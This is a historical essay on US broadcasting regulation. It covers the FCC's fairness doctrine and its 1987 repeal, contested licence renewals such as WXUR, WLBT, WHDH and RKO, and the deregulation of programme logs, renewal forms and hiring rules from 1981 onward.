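The FCC refused to renew one licence, that of WXUR in Media, a town near Philadelphia, after a dispute that was largely about fairness. The station's manager, John Norris, also managed WGCB, the station in the Red Lion case. WLBT in Mississippi also lost its licence after complaints about one-sided programmes, but that case was mainly about racial discrimination.

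In 1964 the Faith Theological Seminary agreed to buy WXUR's owner, the Brandywine-Main Line company. The president of the seminary's board was Carl McIntire, a fundamentalist preacher whose daily programme had just lost its outlet in the Philadelphia area. Some fifteen community groups and a number of churches objected. They said McIntire distorted the facts about race relations and other public issues, and would never allow his opponents a fair hearing. The seminary promised equal access for all religious faiths and a weekly discussion called *Interfaith Forum*. The FCC approved the sale in March 1965 without holding a hearing, but reminded the new owners in detail of their duties under the doctrine.

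The owners took over on 29 April. Within nine days they had introduced seven programmes, nearly all devoted to political controversy, that were not in the schedule they had shown the FCC. *Interfaith Forum* did not appear for seven months, and when it did, people from the seminary interviewed one another. The host of a phone-in programme insulted callers who disagreed with him and cut them off.

Nineteen parties opposed the renewal of WXUR's licence in 1966. A hearing examiner took nearly 8,000 pages of evidence and recommended renewal, partly because the station's small staff could not check every programme. In July 1970 the FCC commissioners overruled him. They found that WXUR had made no reasonable effort to present opposing views, had repeatedly ignored people it attacked, and had misled the FCC about its plans. They said that any one of these findings would have been enough to deny renewal.

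The D.C. Circuit's ruling on appeal, *Brandywine-Main Line Radio, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1972), was less sweeping. Judge Edward Tamm accepted all three grounds. He dismissed the point about WXUR's staff by observing that a station needs someone to protect listeners' rights just as it needs an engineer. But Judge Skelly Wright concurred because WXUR had deceived the FCC about its programmes. Chief Judge David Bazelon at first agreed on that ground alone, then changed his mind and dissented. In a note, the court said it affirmed the decision because of "deception in the acquisition of a broadcasting license", which left open whether a station could lose its licence for unfairness alone.

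In his dissent, Bazelon pointed out that a rule meant to widen debate had led to the closure of a station that provoked debate. He thought that even an order to comply would have stifled WXUR, because a small station could not afford to monitor all its broadcasts and give reply time on every issue. His objection has some force, since Philadelphia had other stations and McIntire's views were not widely available there. But WXUR had obtained its licence by promising different programming, and if the agency had ignored that deception, it could hardly have relied on the promises of later applicants.

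### Cigarette commercials

The doctrine's clearest effect on what stations aired began with a complaint by John Banzhaf, a New York lawyer, after WCBS-TV refused him time to answer its cigarette commercials. In a letter of 2 June 1967, which Kahn reprints, the FCC ruled that the commercials presented one side of a controversial issue, the desirability of smoking. Stations that carried them had to give significant, though not equal, time to the case against smoking.

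Tobacco companies and broadcasters challenged the FCC in court, arguing that Congress had removed the question from the agency's authority in 1965 when it required health warnings on cigarette packets. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument on 21 November 1968 in a ruling by Bazelon, who later lost faith in the doctrine. *Studies and Reports*, a collection of documents on the doctrine, includes the ruling.

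Stations broadcast large numbers of anti-smoking messages free of charge, and one for every three cigarette commercials came to be accepted as enough to comply. Banzhaf founded Action on Smoking and Health, which monitored stations' compliance. Cigarette consumption per adult fell in 1968, 1969 and 1970. In January 1971 a new law took cigarette commercials off the air, and stations dropped most of the free messages because they no longer had commercials to balance. Consumption then rose slightly. The timing suggests that the messages worked, although other publicity about the dangers of smoking makes it hard to say how much of the decline they caused.

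The doctrine was unusually easy to apply to cigarette commercials. They ran every day and were easy to count, the opposing view was obvious, and one determined group devoted itself to enforcement. Applying the doctrine to other advertisements was harder. In 1971 the Wilderness Society complained about Esso commercials about the planned Alaska oil pipeline. On NBC, Esso had about twice as much airtime as its critics, but its messages appeared almost five times as often. The FCC rejected the complaint, and the commissioners could not agree on how to measure balance. In 1974 the agency stopped applying the doctrine to ordinary product advertising.

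### Complaints as a political weapon

Some political operatives in the 1960s hoped to use the doctrine to drive programmes off the air. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976) that the Democratic Party had helped Fred Cook with an article attacking right-wing radio and had bought copies of his book on Goldwater. The party's allies then pressed stations across the country for reply time. By the organisers' count, they sent more than a thousand letters during the 1964 campaign, when Lyndon Johnson was president, and won nearly 1,700 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, who had served in the Kennedy administration, told Friendly that the strategy was to harass right-wing broadcasters until their programmes became too expensive to continue.

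In *The Radio Right* (2020), the historian Paul Matzko describes a censorship campaign that started in Kennedy's White House and combined fairness complaints with tax audits of conservative broadcasters. He argues that it worked, because many stations dropped the radio preacher Carl McIntire and others like him rather than face demands for free airtime to reply.

Cook denied that he had acted as the party's agent, and the extent of White House direction remains in dispute. The WXUR record shows that the churches, unions and civil rights groups that complained about McIntire had grievances of their own. It is also hard to tell why a particular station cancelled a programme, since a preacher who offended listeners could be bad for business even without FCC pressure. The evidence that officials and party workers wanted to silence these broadcasters is therefore stronger than the evidence of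 how many they silenced. But their plan did not depend on winning cases, because a small station that sold a preacher fifteen minutes for a few dollars lost money if it then had to give his critics fifteen minutes for free.

Under Nixon, most of the pressure on broadcasters bypassed the complaint procedure. Rowan describes how presidential assistants pressed Dean Burch, the FCC chairman, to demand transcripts of network commentators' remarks after a presidential news conference. The director of the White House Office of Telecommunications Policy reminded stations that the FCC could hold them responsible for the network programmes they carried. Nixon also encouraged challenges to the *Washington Post*'s television licences. These methods relied on the general power to license and would have been available without a fairness doctrine.

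Not everyone in Nixon's administration liked the doctrine either. According to *Fairness Doctrine*, a file from the telecommunications office, Antonin Scalia, then a lawyer there, objected when the D.C. Circuit ruled that stations could not refuse all paid editorials. He called that ruling a step towards control of content "more pernicious than the Fairness Doctrine". The Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 1973.

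### How the doctrine met the four tests

The reply rules were specific enough that a station could work out whom it had to notify and by when. The general doctrine was vaguer because its application depended on how one defined the issue. As CBS had shown in the helmet case, a broadcaster could win by defining the issue more broadly or more narrowly. Geller, a communications lawyer whom Rowan quotes, observed that even timing the two sides with a stopwatch required officials to decide which remarks belonged to which side.

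To show that a station was unfair, listeners had to know what it had broadcast besides the programme they objected to. WXUR's opponents monitored the station for two weeks, but few others went to such trouble. The duty to cover public issues at all was even harder to check. Chamberlin's *Lessons in Regulating Information Flow* (1982) concluded that the FCC's efforts to promote such programmes had been half-hearted for decades, then burdensome, and generally ineffective throughout. This weakness also undermined the duty to provide balance, because a station that avoided controversy had nothing to balance.

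The formal penalties were too mild to frighten stations. But a lawyer for the National Association of Broadcasters told Rowan that stations believed their licences were at risk whenever a fairness issue arose, and even a successful defence cost money. Small stations had the most reason to worry about that cost, whether or not they had been unfair.

The doctrine did better on the fourth test than many licence conditions because anyone could complain. But in 1981 only three individuals took a complaint as far as a ruling, and all three were lawyers. Organised groups had a much better chance of getting that far, and they included people like Ruder's colleagues, who had a motive to enforce the rule against their opponents but not against their friends.

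The doctrine had therefore largely stopped working for ordinary listeners well before its repeal, although a well-organised complainant could still get results. It was also open to political use. The evidence that broadcasters had captured the FCC is weaker. Lionel Van Deerlin, who had chaired the House subcommittee on broadcasting, recalled the manager of a prosperous television station saying of the doctrine, "We like it." A station could cite its record of compliance when it sought renewal, which helped it to fend off rivals. This explains why an established owner might like the doctrine, but it does not show that owners had steered the FCC into adopting it or into turning complaints away.

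### Repeal

By 1985 the FCC wanted to end the doctrine. Its chairman, Mark Fowler, thought cable and satellite television had made the scarcity rationale obsolete. The Supreme Court had said in a footnote to a 1984 decision that it would have to reconsider *Red Lion* if the FCC showed that the doctrine reduced speech. The agency invited evidence, received formal comments from more than a hundred parties and held two days of hearings.

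According to the FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985), the doctrine had rested on the assumptions that frequencies were so few that licensees had to act as trustees, that a government rule was the best way to give the public a range of views, and that this rule did widen the range. The commissioners now rejected this reasoning, writing that the number of media outlets had grown enormously since 1969 and that the doctrine was discouraging stations from covering controversial issues.

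Much of the evidence that the doctrine discouraged controversial programmes came from broadcasters, who knew best why they had cancelled a programme but also stood to gain from repeal. The FCC's enforcement record contains evidence for and against this effect. A station had very little chance of losing a case, so a well-informed owner had little to fear. But the FCC had made complaints difficult because it thought that owners would otherwise avoid controversy.

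The commissioners nevertheless left the doctrine in force because they were not sure whether Congress had made it law in 1959, and because repeal bills were pending. In 1986 a D.C. Circuit panel that included Scalia, by then a judge, resolved the doubt about the 1959 law by ruling that the amendment had not required the FCC to keep the doctrine.

The case that ended the doctrine began in 1982, when WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, New York, carried advertisements that called a nuclear power plant a sound investment. A local group, the Syracuse Peace Council, complained that the station had not presented the other side, and the FCC agreed in 1984. WTVH's owner, the Meredith Corporation, argued that the doctrine was unconstitutional, but the FCC declined to consider the argument. In January 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC could not enforce the doctrine against Meredith without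 considering its constitutional defence.

Congress tried to save the doctrine by writing it explicitly into law. President Reagan vetoed the bill in June 1987 on free speech grounds, and Congress did not override the veto. On 4 August the FCC withdrew its finding against WTVH and announced that it would no longer enforce the doctrine, which it said violated the First Amendment and did not serve the public interest. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 1989, but only on the public interest ground, so *Red Lion* remained the law.

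The personal attack and political editorial rules lasted until October 2000, when the same court ordered their repeal because the FCC had still not justified them. In 2011 the agency deleted the last references to the doctrine from its rulebook.

### Talk radio after 1987

In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested the claim that the doctrine discouraged discussion. They compared the formats of AM and FM radio stations before and after its repeal in 1987. News, talk and public affairs formats should have declined after repeal if the doctrine had encouraged stations to cover public issues. Instead they spread, and by 1995 the share of AM stations with such formats was several times its 1987 level. Hazlett and Sosa concluded that the doctrine had suppressed this kind of programming.

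The repeal coincided with other changes in radio. Music listeners had been moving to FM, which sounded better, and AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Satellites made it cheap to send a live programme to hundreds of stations, and toll-free numbers let people call in from anywhere. Rush Limbaugh, the most successful of the new conservative hosts, began national syndication in August 1988 and attracted an audience that other stations wanted to share. Talk grew much faster on AM than on FM, which the loss of music listeners can explain but the repeal cannot, because the doctrine had applied equally to both bands.

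Repeal may better explain what the new programmes were like. Under the doctrine, a station that carried three hours of conservative commentary every day would have had to give a reasonable amount of time to opposing views. McIntire and Hargis still broadcast one-sided programmes in the 1960s, but the stations that carried them risked demands for free time, and after 1987 Limbaugh's did not. The format figures cannot show whether listeners heard more than one side after repeal, because a station that broadcast Limbaugh counted as a talk station whether or not it also broadcast his critics.

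## Licence renewal hearings in the United States, 1946 to 1996

A fairness complaint worried station owners mainly because the FCC might raise it when their licence came up for renewal. From the 1940s until 1981 a broadcasting licence lasted at most three years. Before it ran out, the owner sent the FCC an application describing the station's recent programmes and its plans for the next term. FCC staff approved nearly all of these applications without a hearing.

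Opposition made the process much longer. From 1960 outsiders could file petitions to deny, which the station answered in writing. If the answer did not settle the matter, the FCC held a hearing. An examiner, who worked much like a judge, took evidence and wrote an initial decision. The commissioners could overrule the examiner, and the loser could appeal to the D.C. Circuit. A company that wanted the frequency could also apply for it when the licence expired. The FCC then held a comparative hearing to choose between the company and the licence holder.

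### The Blue Book

In March 1946 the FCC admitted in a report, *Public Service Responsibility of Broadcast Licensees*, that it had been renewing licences without checking whether owners had kept their promises. The report, known as the Blue Book because of its cover, compared what several stations had promised with what they broadcast. WBAL in Baltimore, owned by the Hearst newspaper company, did badly in the comparison. The FCC said that at future renewals it would look at a station's unsponsored programmes, local live programmes, discussion of public issues and amount of advertising.

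Broadcasters attacked the Blue Book as censorship. The FCC never formally withdrew it, but no station lost its licence for failing to meet its standards. Hearst's station WBAL was the obvious test, because two newspaper columnists, Drew Pearson and Robert Allen, had applied for its frequency. *The Recognition of Legitimate Renewal Expectancies in Broadcast Licensing* (Gold, 1980) reports that in 1951 the commissioners found the challengers superior because their owners would take more part in running the station and had fewer other media interests. But the commissioners renewed Hearst's licence because its service had been acceptable and they would not risk replacing it with an untested one. The decision made it almost impossible for a newcomer, who had no record, to beat a station with an adequate one.

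Applicants' promises deserved suspicion. Gold cites an FCC sample of 35 contested cases from 1952 to 1965, in which the winners promised on average to give 31.5 per cent of their airtime to local live programmes but delivered 11.8 per cent. In 1965, the FCC largely stopped comparing programme plans and gave more weight to who would own and manage the station, rather than holding owners to their promises as the Blue Book had proposed.

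### WLBT and its viewers

WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, served an area where almost 45 per cent of the people were Black. In 1955 viewers complained that it had cut off a network programme on race relations featuring a lawyer for the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The station showed a sign that read "Sorry, Cable Trouble". Another complaint, in 1957, was that WLBT had broadcast a programme in favour of segregation and refused to give the other side airtime. The FCC called such failures isolated and renewed the licence for a full term. It investigated in 1963, after riots over the admission of a Black student to the University of Mississippi brought more complaints.

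The United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination with members in the area, acted before the result was known. In 1964 Everett Parker, who ran its communications office, had a week of WLBT's programmes monitored and recorded. The church, one of its local congregations and two Black civil rights leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert Smith, then filed a petition to deny. They told the FCC that Black people appeared on WLBT far less than white people, that its programmes generally treated Black people with disrespect, and that it carried too many commercials.

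The FCC replied in 1965 that the petitioners had no standing, the right to take part as a party. Only someone who stood to lose money or suffer signal interference had it. The commissioners considered the complaints anyway and called it "a close question" whether to hold a hearing. They renewed the licence for one year, on condition that WLBT obey the fairness doctrine, end its discriminatory programming, and consult local leaders, including civil rights activists. They argued that Jackson needed a well-run station immediately.

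The United Church of Christ appealed, and in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966) Judge Warren Burger of the D.C. Circuit held that responsible representatives of the audience must be allowed to take part in renewal proceedings. He pointed out that the FCC's rule allowed a company that competed with a station owner in selling household appliances to object to a renewal, but not the station's viewers. The FCC had admitted that it could not monitor thousands of stations, and rival broadcasters might not object to a renewal in the hope that others would not object to theirs. The FCC feared that too many people would object, but Burger expected legal costs to keep the numbers down.

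Burger also rejected the one-year renewal. Its conditions were already implicit in every licence, and WLBT denied having done anything wrong, so the FCC had no reason to expect the station to change. He compared the decision to posting "the Wolf to guard the Sheep" and ordered a hearing.

At the hearing, the examiner required the church to prove its case, although an owner seeking renewal normally has to show that it deserves one. He dismissed the week of monitoring as "worthless". One viewer testified that the picture had vanished just as the Woolworth's lunch counter in Jackson, the scene of a civil rights sit-in, came on the screen. The viewer said that a man at WLBT had confirmed by telephone that the picture vanished for that reason, but the examiner struck out the man's answer as hearsay. He also discounted evidence that a commentator had used racial insults on the air, partly because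 the witnesses could not give dates. In 1968 the commissioners accepted most of his conclusions and renewed the licence for three years.

Burger issued his second ruling for the D.C. Circuit, *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ* (1969), three days before he became Chief Justice of the United States. He accused the examiner of "neutrality-in-favor-of-the-licensee" and called the conduct of the case "beyond repair". He cancelled the renewal and told the FCC to invite new applications instead of sending the case back for another try. The FCC protested that only it could refuse a renewal. Two judges answered that they had not disqualified the owner, Lamar Life Broadcasting, which was free to compete with other applicants for the licence.

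A non-profit group with Black and white directors, Communications Improvement, took over WLBT in 1971 and soon appointed a Black general manager, William Dilday. By 1980 the permanent licence had gone to TV-3, a mostly Black-owned company chaired by Aaron Henry. The duty that the station neglected had existed throughout, but removing the owner took two court rulings against the regulator and sixteen years from the first complaint.

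### Rivals for the same frequency

In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* that rival applicants were entitled to a hearing before the FCC chose between them. But few companies tried to win a licence by challenging its holder. After the WBAL decision, the FCC had to decide only one comparative renewal case between 1952 and 1969.

WHDH-TV in Boston, whose parent company published the *Herald-Traveler* newspaper, was the exception that alarmed broadcasters. The station's president, Robert Choate, had held improper private meetings with the FCC's chairman while competing for the channel, so in 1962 the FCC gave WHDH a licence for only four months. New rivals applied for the channel when that licence expired. The FCC's *In the Matter of WHDH, Inc* (1969) records that the examiner preferred WHDH because it had an operating record, whereas its opponents' promises were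 "just so much talk". He admitted that WHDH would have stood little chance under the standard criteria.

The commissioners overruled him by three votes to one in January 1969. They decided that an average record should earn WHDH no credit, and that Boston Broadcasters would add more diversity to the city's media and involve its owners more closely in the station. WHDH went off the air in March 1972, and the newspaper closed a few months later. The replacement, WCVB, became known for making an unusual amount of local television, and its owners sold it a decade later for $220 million. Its programming is evidence that a challenger could keep its word, while the sale price shows why people might challenge a licence for profit rather than to make better programmes.

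Rivals filed 11 competing applications across the country in the seven years before the decision and 24 in the two years after it. *Broadcasting*, a trade magazine, warned that stations worth more than $3 billion were in danger. Krasnow (1982), in *The Politics of Broadcast Regulation*, describes the lobbying that began almost at once. Krasnow was the chief lawyer of the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's main lobby group.

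Senator John Pastore introduced a bill that would have let the FCC consider a rival applicant only after it had refused to renew the current holder's licence. More than a hundred members of the House sponsored similar bills. Pastore said that a broadcaster who did a good job should not have a sword hanging over him every three years. Black Efforts for Soul in Television picketed the National Association of Broadcasters, calling the bill "backdoor racism" because white owners held nearly all licences and the bill would keep it that way. Most FCC commissioners also opposed the bill, arguing that the threat of a rival encouraged lazy stations to improve.

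The bill stalled, but in January 1970 the FCC, with two new members appointed by President Nixon, achieved much the same result by issuing a policy statement without inviting public comment. If a station's programmes had been "substantially attuned" to local needs and it had no serious deficiencies, the FCC would renew its licence without comparing the station with rival applicants. Black Efforts for Soul in Television and a public interest law firm, the Citizens Communications Center, challenged the statement in court.

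In June 1971, the D.C. Circuit held in *Citizens Communications Center v. FCC* that the Communications Act entitled a qualified rival to a full comparison with the existing licence holder. The court noted that racial minorities owned no more than a dozen of about 7,500 broadcast licences. But it also said that a licence holder's superior record should count as "a plus of major significance". Since the FCC would decide which records were superior, a licence holder could face a full hearing and still be almost certain to win.

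### How the renewal expectancy grew

Lawyers called this advantage a renewal expectancy. A dispute over WESH-TV in Daytona Beach, Florida, established its limits. The station's owner, Cowles Broadcasting, applied for renewal in October 1969, and Central Florida Enterprises applied for the same channel. The hearing judge described WESH's record as "thoroughly acceptable". In 1976 the commissioners voted four to three to renew the licence, and the majority called the record "superior". Glen Robinson, who dissented, compared such hearings to professional wrestling, in which the audience knows who will win and watches to see how it is done.

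A few months later the FCC stopped calling Cowles's record "superior" and described it instead as "sound, favorable and substantially above a level of mediocre service". The D.C. Circuit threw out the renewal in 1978. It found that Central Florida had done better on the main points of comparison, but that the FCC had still preferred Cowles because of what it called "administrative feel". After Cowles and the FCC asked for a rehearing, the judges softened their opinion and said that "meritorious" service could earn a licence holder a substantial advantage.

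The FCC renewed the licence again in 1981, this time with fuller reasons. News and public affairs took up almost 16 per cent of WESH's schedule, more than the average for network stations in the 25 largest markets. The commissioners argued that a challenger's plans might never be carried out, that owners would invest less if good service did not help them keep their licences, and that treating everyone as a new applicant would restructure the industry haphazardly. In 1982, more than twelve years after the case began, the D.C. Circuit accepted this reasoning, though it remained troubled that no ordinary television licence holder had ever lost a comparative renewal.

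The argument about investment is reasonable, since a station that might lose its licence every three years, whatever it broadcast, has little reason to build a newsroom. But the threat of a rival can improve poor stations only if they sometimes lose their licences, and the FCC would not say in advance what counted as poor. Henry Geller, its former general counsel, wanted percentage guidelines for local and informational programmes, and supporters suggested 15 per cent. The FCC had considered numerical standards for six years before rejecting them in 1977 because it thought stations would pad their schedules to reach the figure.

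Hearings also cost a great deal. Gold, citing Robinson's dissent, says the initial stage alone could cost $3.5 million. One licence holder facing challenges in Miami and Jacksonville told the FCC that its staff had gone through 14,000 pages to answer one of 299 written questions. Tollin and Kirk, in *The Comparative Renewal Process* (1993), repeat this complaint and add that challengers virtually never won once the FCC had awarded a renewal expectancy. Both were communications lawyers who wanted to spare mobile telephone companies the same procedure, and they thought the FCC was right to prefer a proven record. The D.C. Circuit was less patient with the FCC, remarking in 1984 that it had "too long hungered for just one instance" of the FCC properly denying a renewal expectancy.

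### RKO General

RKO General, a subsidiary of the General Tire and Rubber Company, owned four television and twelve radio stations. In 1965, Fidelity Television applied for the channel used by RKO's Los Angeles station, KHJ-TV. The examiner called KHJ's programmes poor and recommended Fidelity. In 1973 the commissioners rated them average instead and renewed KHJ's licence, but made the renewal depend on a separate case about RKO's Boston station, WNAC-TV.

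In June 1980 the FCC ruled by four votes to three that RKO lacked the character to hold its Boston licence, because its parent company, General Tire, had made improper payments at home and abroad. The ruling also put RKO's Los Angeles and New York licences at risk. According to Krasnow, some estimates of the total at stake reached $600 million. In 1981 the D.C. Circuit upheld the loss of the Boston licence on the narrower ground that RKO had not been candid with the FCC, and sent the other two cases back to the commission.

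RKO kept its New York licence after Congress passed a law in 1982 that gave a new term to a station willing to move to New Jersey, which had no commercial VHF station. Scores of applicants applied for the company's remaining licences. In 1987 an FCC judge found RKO unfit to hold any of them, but the agency encouraged settlements and let RKO sell its stations. Disney bought KHJ for $324 million in 1988, with roughly a third going to Fidelity and the rest to RKO. *Transformation* (Sterling, 2006) values the fourteen licences then in dispute at over a billion dollars. RKO had to leave broadcasting, but it was generally paid for its stations, except in Boston.

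### Paying challengers to withdraw

Station owners commonly paid challengers to withdraw, because even a challenger that was bound to lose could cost them years of legal fees. Fidelity's share of the KHJ sale was an extreme example. In 1979 Cowles offered Central Florida $1.5 million for its expenses and a seat on the Cowles board for its president. The FCC asked the D.C. Circuit to approve the deal, but the court refused.

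Citizen groups usually bargained for changes at the station. In 1969 Black organisations in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, withdrew their petition against KTAL-TV after the station promised to meet with them regularly and hire Black reporters. The United Church of Christ had helped the organisations, and KTAL agreed to repay about $15,000 of the church's costs. The FCC refused to allow the payment, but in 1972 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency could approve such reimbursements.

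Supporters thought these agreements did more for viewers than hearings did. A station could start hiring within weeks, and the government did not have to tell it what to broadcast. Reimbursement mattered because a local group could not recover its costs through higher profits, as a successful rival could. Critics objected that private parties were trading away a public proceeding. If a petitioner had evidence of serious misconduct, the FCC might never examine it properly once the petition was withdrawn. The prospect of payment could also attract petitions from people who had no evidence.

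The FCC was particularly wary of agreements about programmes. In 1973 it rejected one in which the buyers of an Ohio radio station, WGLN, promised to survey local listeners. WGLN would bring back progressive rock if a nearby station stopped playing it, at least 20 per cent of listeners preferred it and the format was affordable. The FCC said that the buyers had given up a decision that the licence holder must make for itself.

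In 1989 the FCC restricted payments to challengers who withdrew. A rival applicant could get nothing for withdrawing before the judge's initial decision, and only its legitimate expenses after that. Petitioners could also receive no more than their expenses. This removed most of the profit from a weak challenge, but a group could still drop its petition in return for promises about hiring or service.

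### What Congress changed in 1996

Broadcasters came close to ending comparative renewals in 1974, when the House voted 379 to 14 and the Senate 69 to 2 for bills that would have made the FCC judge the licence holder first. The committee chairman, Harley Staggers, was angry that the House version also extended licences to five years, and he blocked negotiations to reconcile the bills. In 1981 Congress extended licence terms to five years for television and seven for radio.

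The Telecommunications Act of 1996 set a maximum licence term of eight years for all stations and barred the FCC from comparing a licence holder with its rivals at renewal. The industry had long wanted both changes. Congress applied the ban to applications filed after 1 May 1995. The Act kept the public interest test, but the postcard renewal form gave the FCC little information to apply it.

Citizens could still file petitions to deny, but they could no longer count on rival companies to investigate stations too. As of 2006, Sterling could find no station that had been refused renewal under the 1996 standard. This suggests that the standard was very easy to meet. It does not prove that stations became worse, because comparative hearings had rarely removed a licensee either.

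### Why stations lost their licences

Scholars count roughly 140 licences that the FCC revoked or refused to renew between 1934 and 1978, or about three a year. The usual reasons were lying to the agency, hiding who controlled the station, fraud and technical violations. Very few cases rested on programmes alone. The cases cannot be sorted exactly by reason because the FCC often gave several reasons for one decision, and a court might then uphold only some of them.

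| Station and year of the deciding ruling | Complaint about its programmes | Why it lost the licence |
|---|---|---|
| WOKO, Albany, 1946 | None | It concealed who owned some of its shares |
| WDKD, South Carolina, 1964 | Vulgar jokes | It lied to the FCC about them |
| WLBT, Jackson, 1969 | Discrimination against Black viewers | The court cancelled the renewal after an unfair hearing |
| WHDH-TV, Boston, 1969 | Average service | The FCC preferred a rival's ownership and management |
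| WXUR, Pennsylvania, 1972 | One-sided politics | It deceived the FCC about its plans |
| Eight Alabama educational stations, 1975 | Discrimination against Black viewers | Programming and hiring, though they reapplied and got their licences back |
| WNAC-TV, Boston, 1981 | None that decided the case | RKO was not candid with the FCC |

WOKO lost its licence in the same year that the Blue Book appeared. For eight years its manager had failed to tell the FCC who really owned 240 of its shares. The appeals court thought that the quality of the station's programmes should count heavily in its favour, and noted that the FCC had not found that the concealment affected any of the FCC's decisions (opinion reprinted by the broadcasters' association, NAB, 1946). The Supreme Court let the FCC's refusal to renew the licence stand. In the spring of 1950, the FCC ordered three small stations' licences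 revoked in one week because control had changed hands without approval, though each station could still ask for a hearing (Broadcasting, 1950).

Officials could prove such offences from documents, and had good reason to punish them because the FCC relied on owners to report truthfully about their own stations. Programmes were harder to judge. Geller thought it easy enough to reject an applicant who proposed no local programmes, but much harder to decide whether a station's output as a whole had served its community. Refusing a licence because of content also raised the free speech questions that had followed the radio commission's cases against Brinkley and Shuler.

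Programmes mattered more than a count of the final legal grounds shows. WDKD and WXUR came to the FCC's attention because of what they broadcast, but the judges upheld the refusals to renew their licences because the owners had lied. Relying on that ground protected broadcasters from losing a licence over their opinions alone, and an owner who made poor programmes but filed accurate forms ran very little risk of losing the licence. It also gave an official who disliked a station a reason to search its paperwork for a false statement.

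## Measurable duties after deregulation in the United States, 1981 to 2024

In January 1981 the FCC stopped requiring commercial radio stations to keep most of the records that showed what they had broadcast. Stations still had what the agency called a "bedrock obligation" to discuss issues that mattered to their communities, but the FCC dropped the rules that had given this duty some substance. It had received more than 20,000 comments on the plan, most of them hostile. In *Statement by Commissioner James H. Quello* (1981), Quello welcomed the order as a "significant deregulatory foot in the door". The FCC also deregulated television in 1984.

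| Subject | Radio rule until 1981 | Television rule until 1984 | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes other than entertainment | 8 per cent of airtime on AM, 6 per cent on FM | 10 per cent, with 5 per cent local and 5 per cent news or public affairs | A duty to cover community issues, with no set amount |
| Advertising | Generally 18 minutes an hour | 16 minutes an hour | No limit |
| Ascertainment | Interviews and surveys | Interviews and surveys | Any reasonable way of identifying local issues |
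| Logs | A record of every programme and commercial | The same | A list of issues and some programmes about them |

If a station's plans fell outside the percentages or advertising limits, FCC staff had to send its application to the commissioners, who could still approve it.

Ascertainment was the formal procedure for identifying a community's problems. Under rules from 1971, a station compiled population figures, interviewed local leaders in 19 categories, surveyed the public and listed the problems to cover. Broadcasters said this cost them between $167 and $20,000 a year. It also caused so many disputes that the FCC's index of the cases ran to nearly 60 pages. The agency complained that it was checking whom a station had interviewed instead of whether the programmes responded to what people said.

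The logs took even more work. The D.C. Circuit's *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1983) cites a government estimate that radio stations spent 18.2 million hours a year on them. With about 8,650 stations on the air, that is roughly 2,100 hours per station, about the work of one full-time employee. The FCC argued that the logs recorded the type and length of each programme but almost nothing about its content, and that nobody needed them once it had dropped the percentage guidelines.

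The court accepted most of the order but sent the decision to abolish programme logs back to the FCC. Citizens had used the logs to show that a station was neglecting its duties. The replacement, an annual list of five to ten issues with examples of programmes, could not show how much a station had done overall. Judge Skelly Wright also noted that much of the FCC's evidence for deregulation came from the logs. The FCC predicted that stations would continue to cover public affairs, but it was abolishing the records needed to check that prediction.

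The FCC never restored the old logs. It required stations to produce the lists every quarter and, after losing in court again in 1985, to include the programmes that had given local issues their most significant treatment. Listeners could now see what a station considered its best work on local issues, but they had to monitor the station to work out how much it broadcast on them in total.

### Renewal by postcard

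In 1981 the FCC also cut the renewal application to the size of a postcard. It dropped questions about news, public affairs and children's programmes. The new form covered hiring, other media interests, foreign ownership, the owner's character and whether the public file was complete. Citizen groups sued, arguing that the agency could not decide whether a station had served the public without asking what it had broadcast.

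Opponents of the FCC's postcard form for licence renewals lost by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Black Citizens for a Fair Media v. Federal Communications Commission* (1983). Judge Robert Bork pointed out that the FCC had other sources of information. It would send a long form to at least 5 per cent of television and non-commercial radio stations, carry out random inspections and investigate complaints. He thought that the risk of an audit would deter violations even at stations that were not audited, and that a lack of public complaints was some evidence that a station was complying.

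Wright replied in dissent that the Communications Act required a finding on each application. Commercial radio was exempt from the long form, so only about 1 per cent of all licence holders would receive it in a given year. The absence of complaints is also poor evidence if people cannot see what they might complain about. Bork answered that television stations still kept full logs that anyone could inspect, but the FCC abolished those logs a year later.

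### Hiring and political advertising

The FCC had regulated stations' hiring since 1969, partly on the theory that a more varied staff would make more varied programmes. By the 1980s it had numerical guidelines for hiring too. When a licence came up for renewal, FCC staff compared the proportion of women and minorities among the station's employees with their share of the local workforce. A station that reached half of that share was unlikely to face further questions.

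In *Lutheran Church-Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998), the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC's equal employment programme put unconstitutional pressure on stations to hire by race. The case concerned two church-owned stations in Missouri that had preferred applicants with knowledge of Lutheran doctrine. The FCC adopted new recruitment rules in 2000. Under one option, stations had to report the race and sex of their applicants. The court struck down those rules in 2001.

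The third version, adopted in 2002, regulated only how stations looked for candidates. Stations with at least five full-time employees had to advertise vacancies widely, notify organisations that asked to hear about them, and take part in activities such as job fairs. They reported on this every year, and the FCC audited about 5 per cent of them annually. An auditor could easily check whether a station had advertised a job, but a station could meet every requirement without any change in the makeup of its workforce. The FCC had stopped collecting figures on race and sex in 2001. In 2024 it voted to resume collecting them and to publish them for each station, but another appeals court overturned that decision in 2025. The ban on discrimination remained in force throughout, and the FCC relied on it in its later inquiry into Disney's diversity programmes.

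The political file fared better in court. Stations must keep a record of who bought political advertisements, what they paid and when the advertisements ran. For decades, people had to visit the station to read these records on paper. In 2012 the FCC ordered television stations to put them online. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the National Association of Broadcasters sued to stop this modest change and that a member of Congress tried to strip the FCC of the power to enforce it. Both attempts failed, and the FCC later extended the rule to radio.

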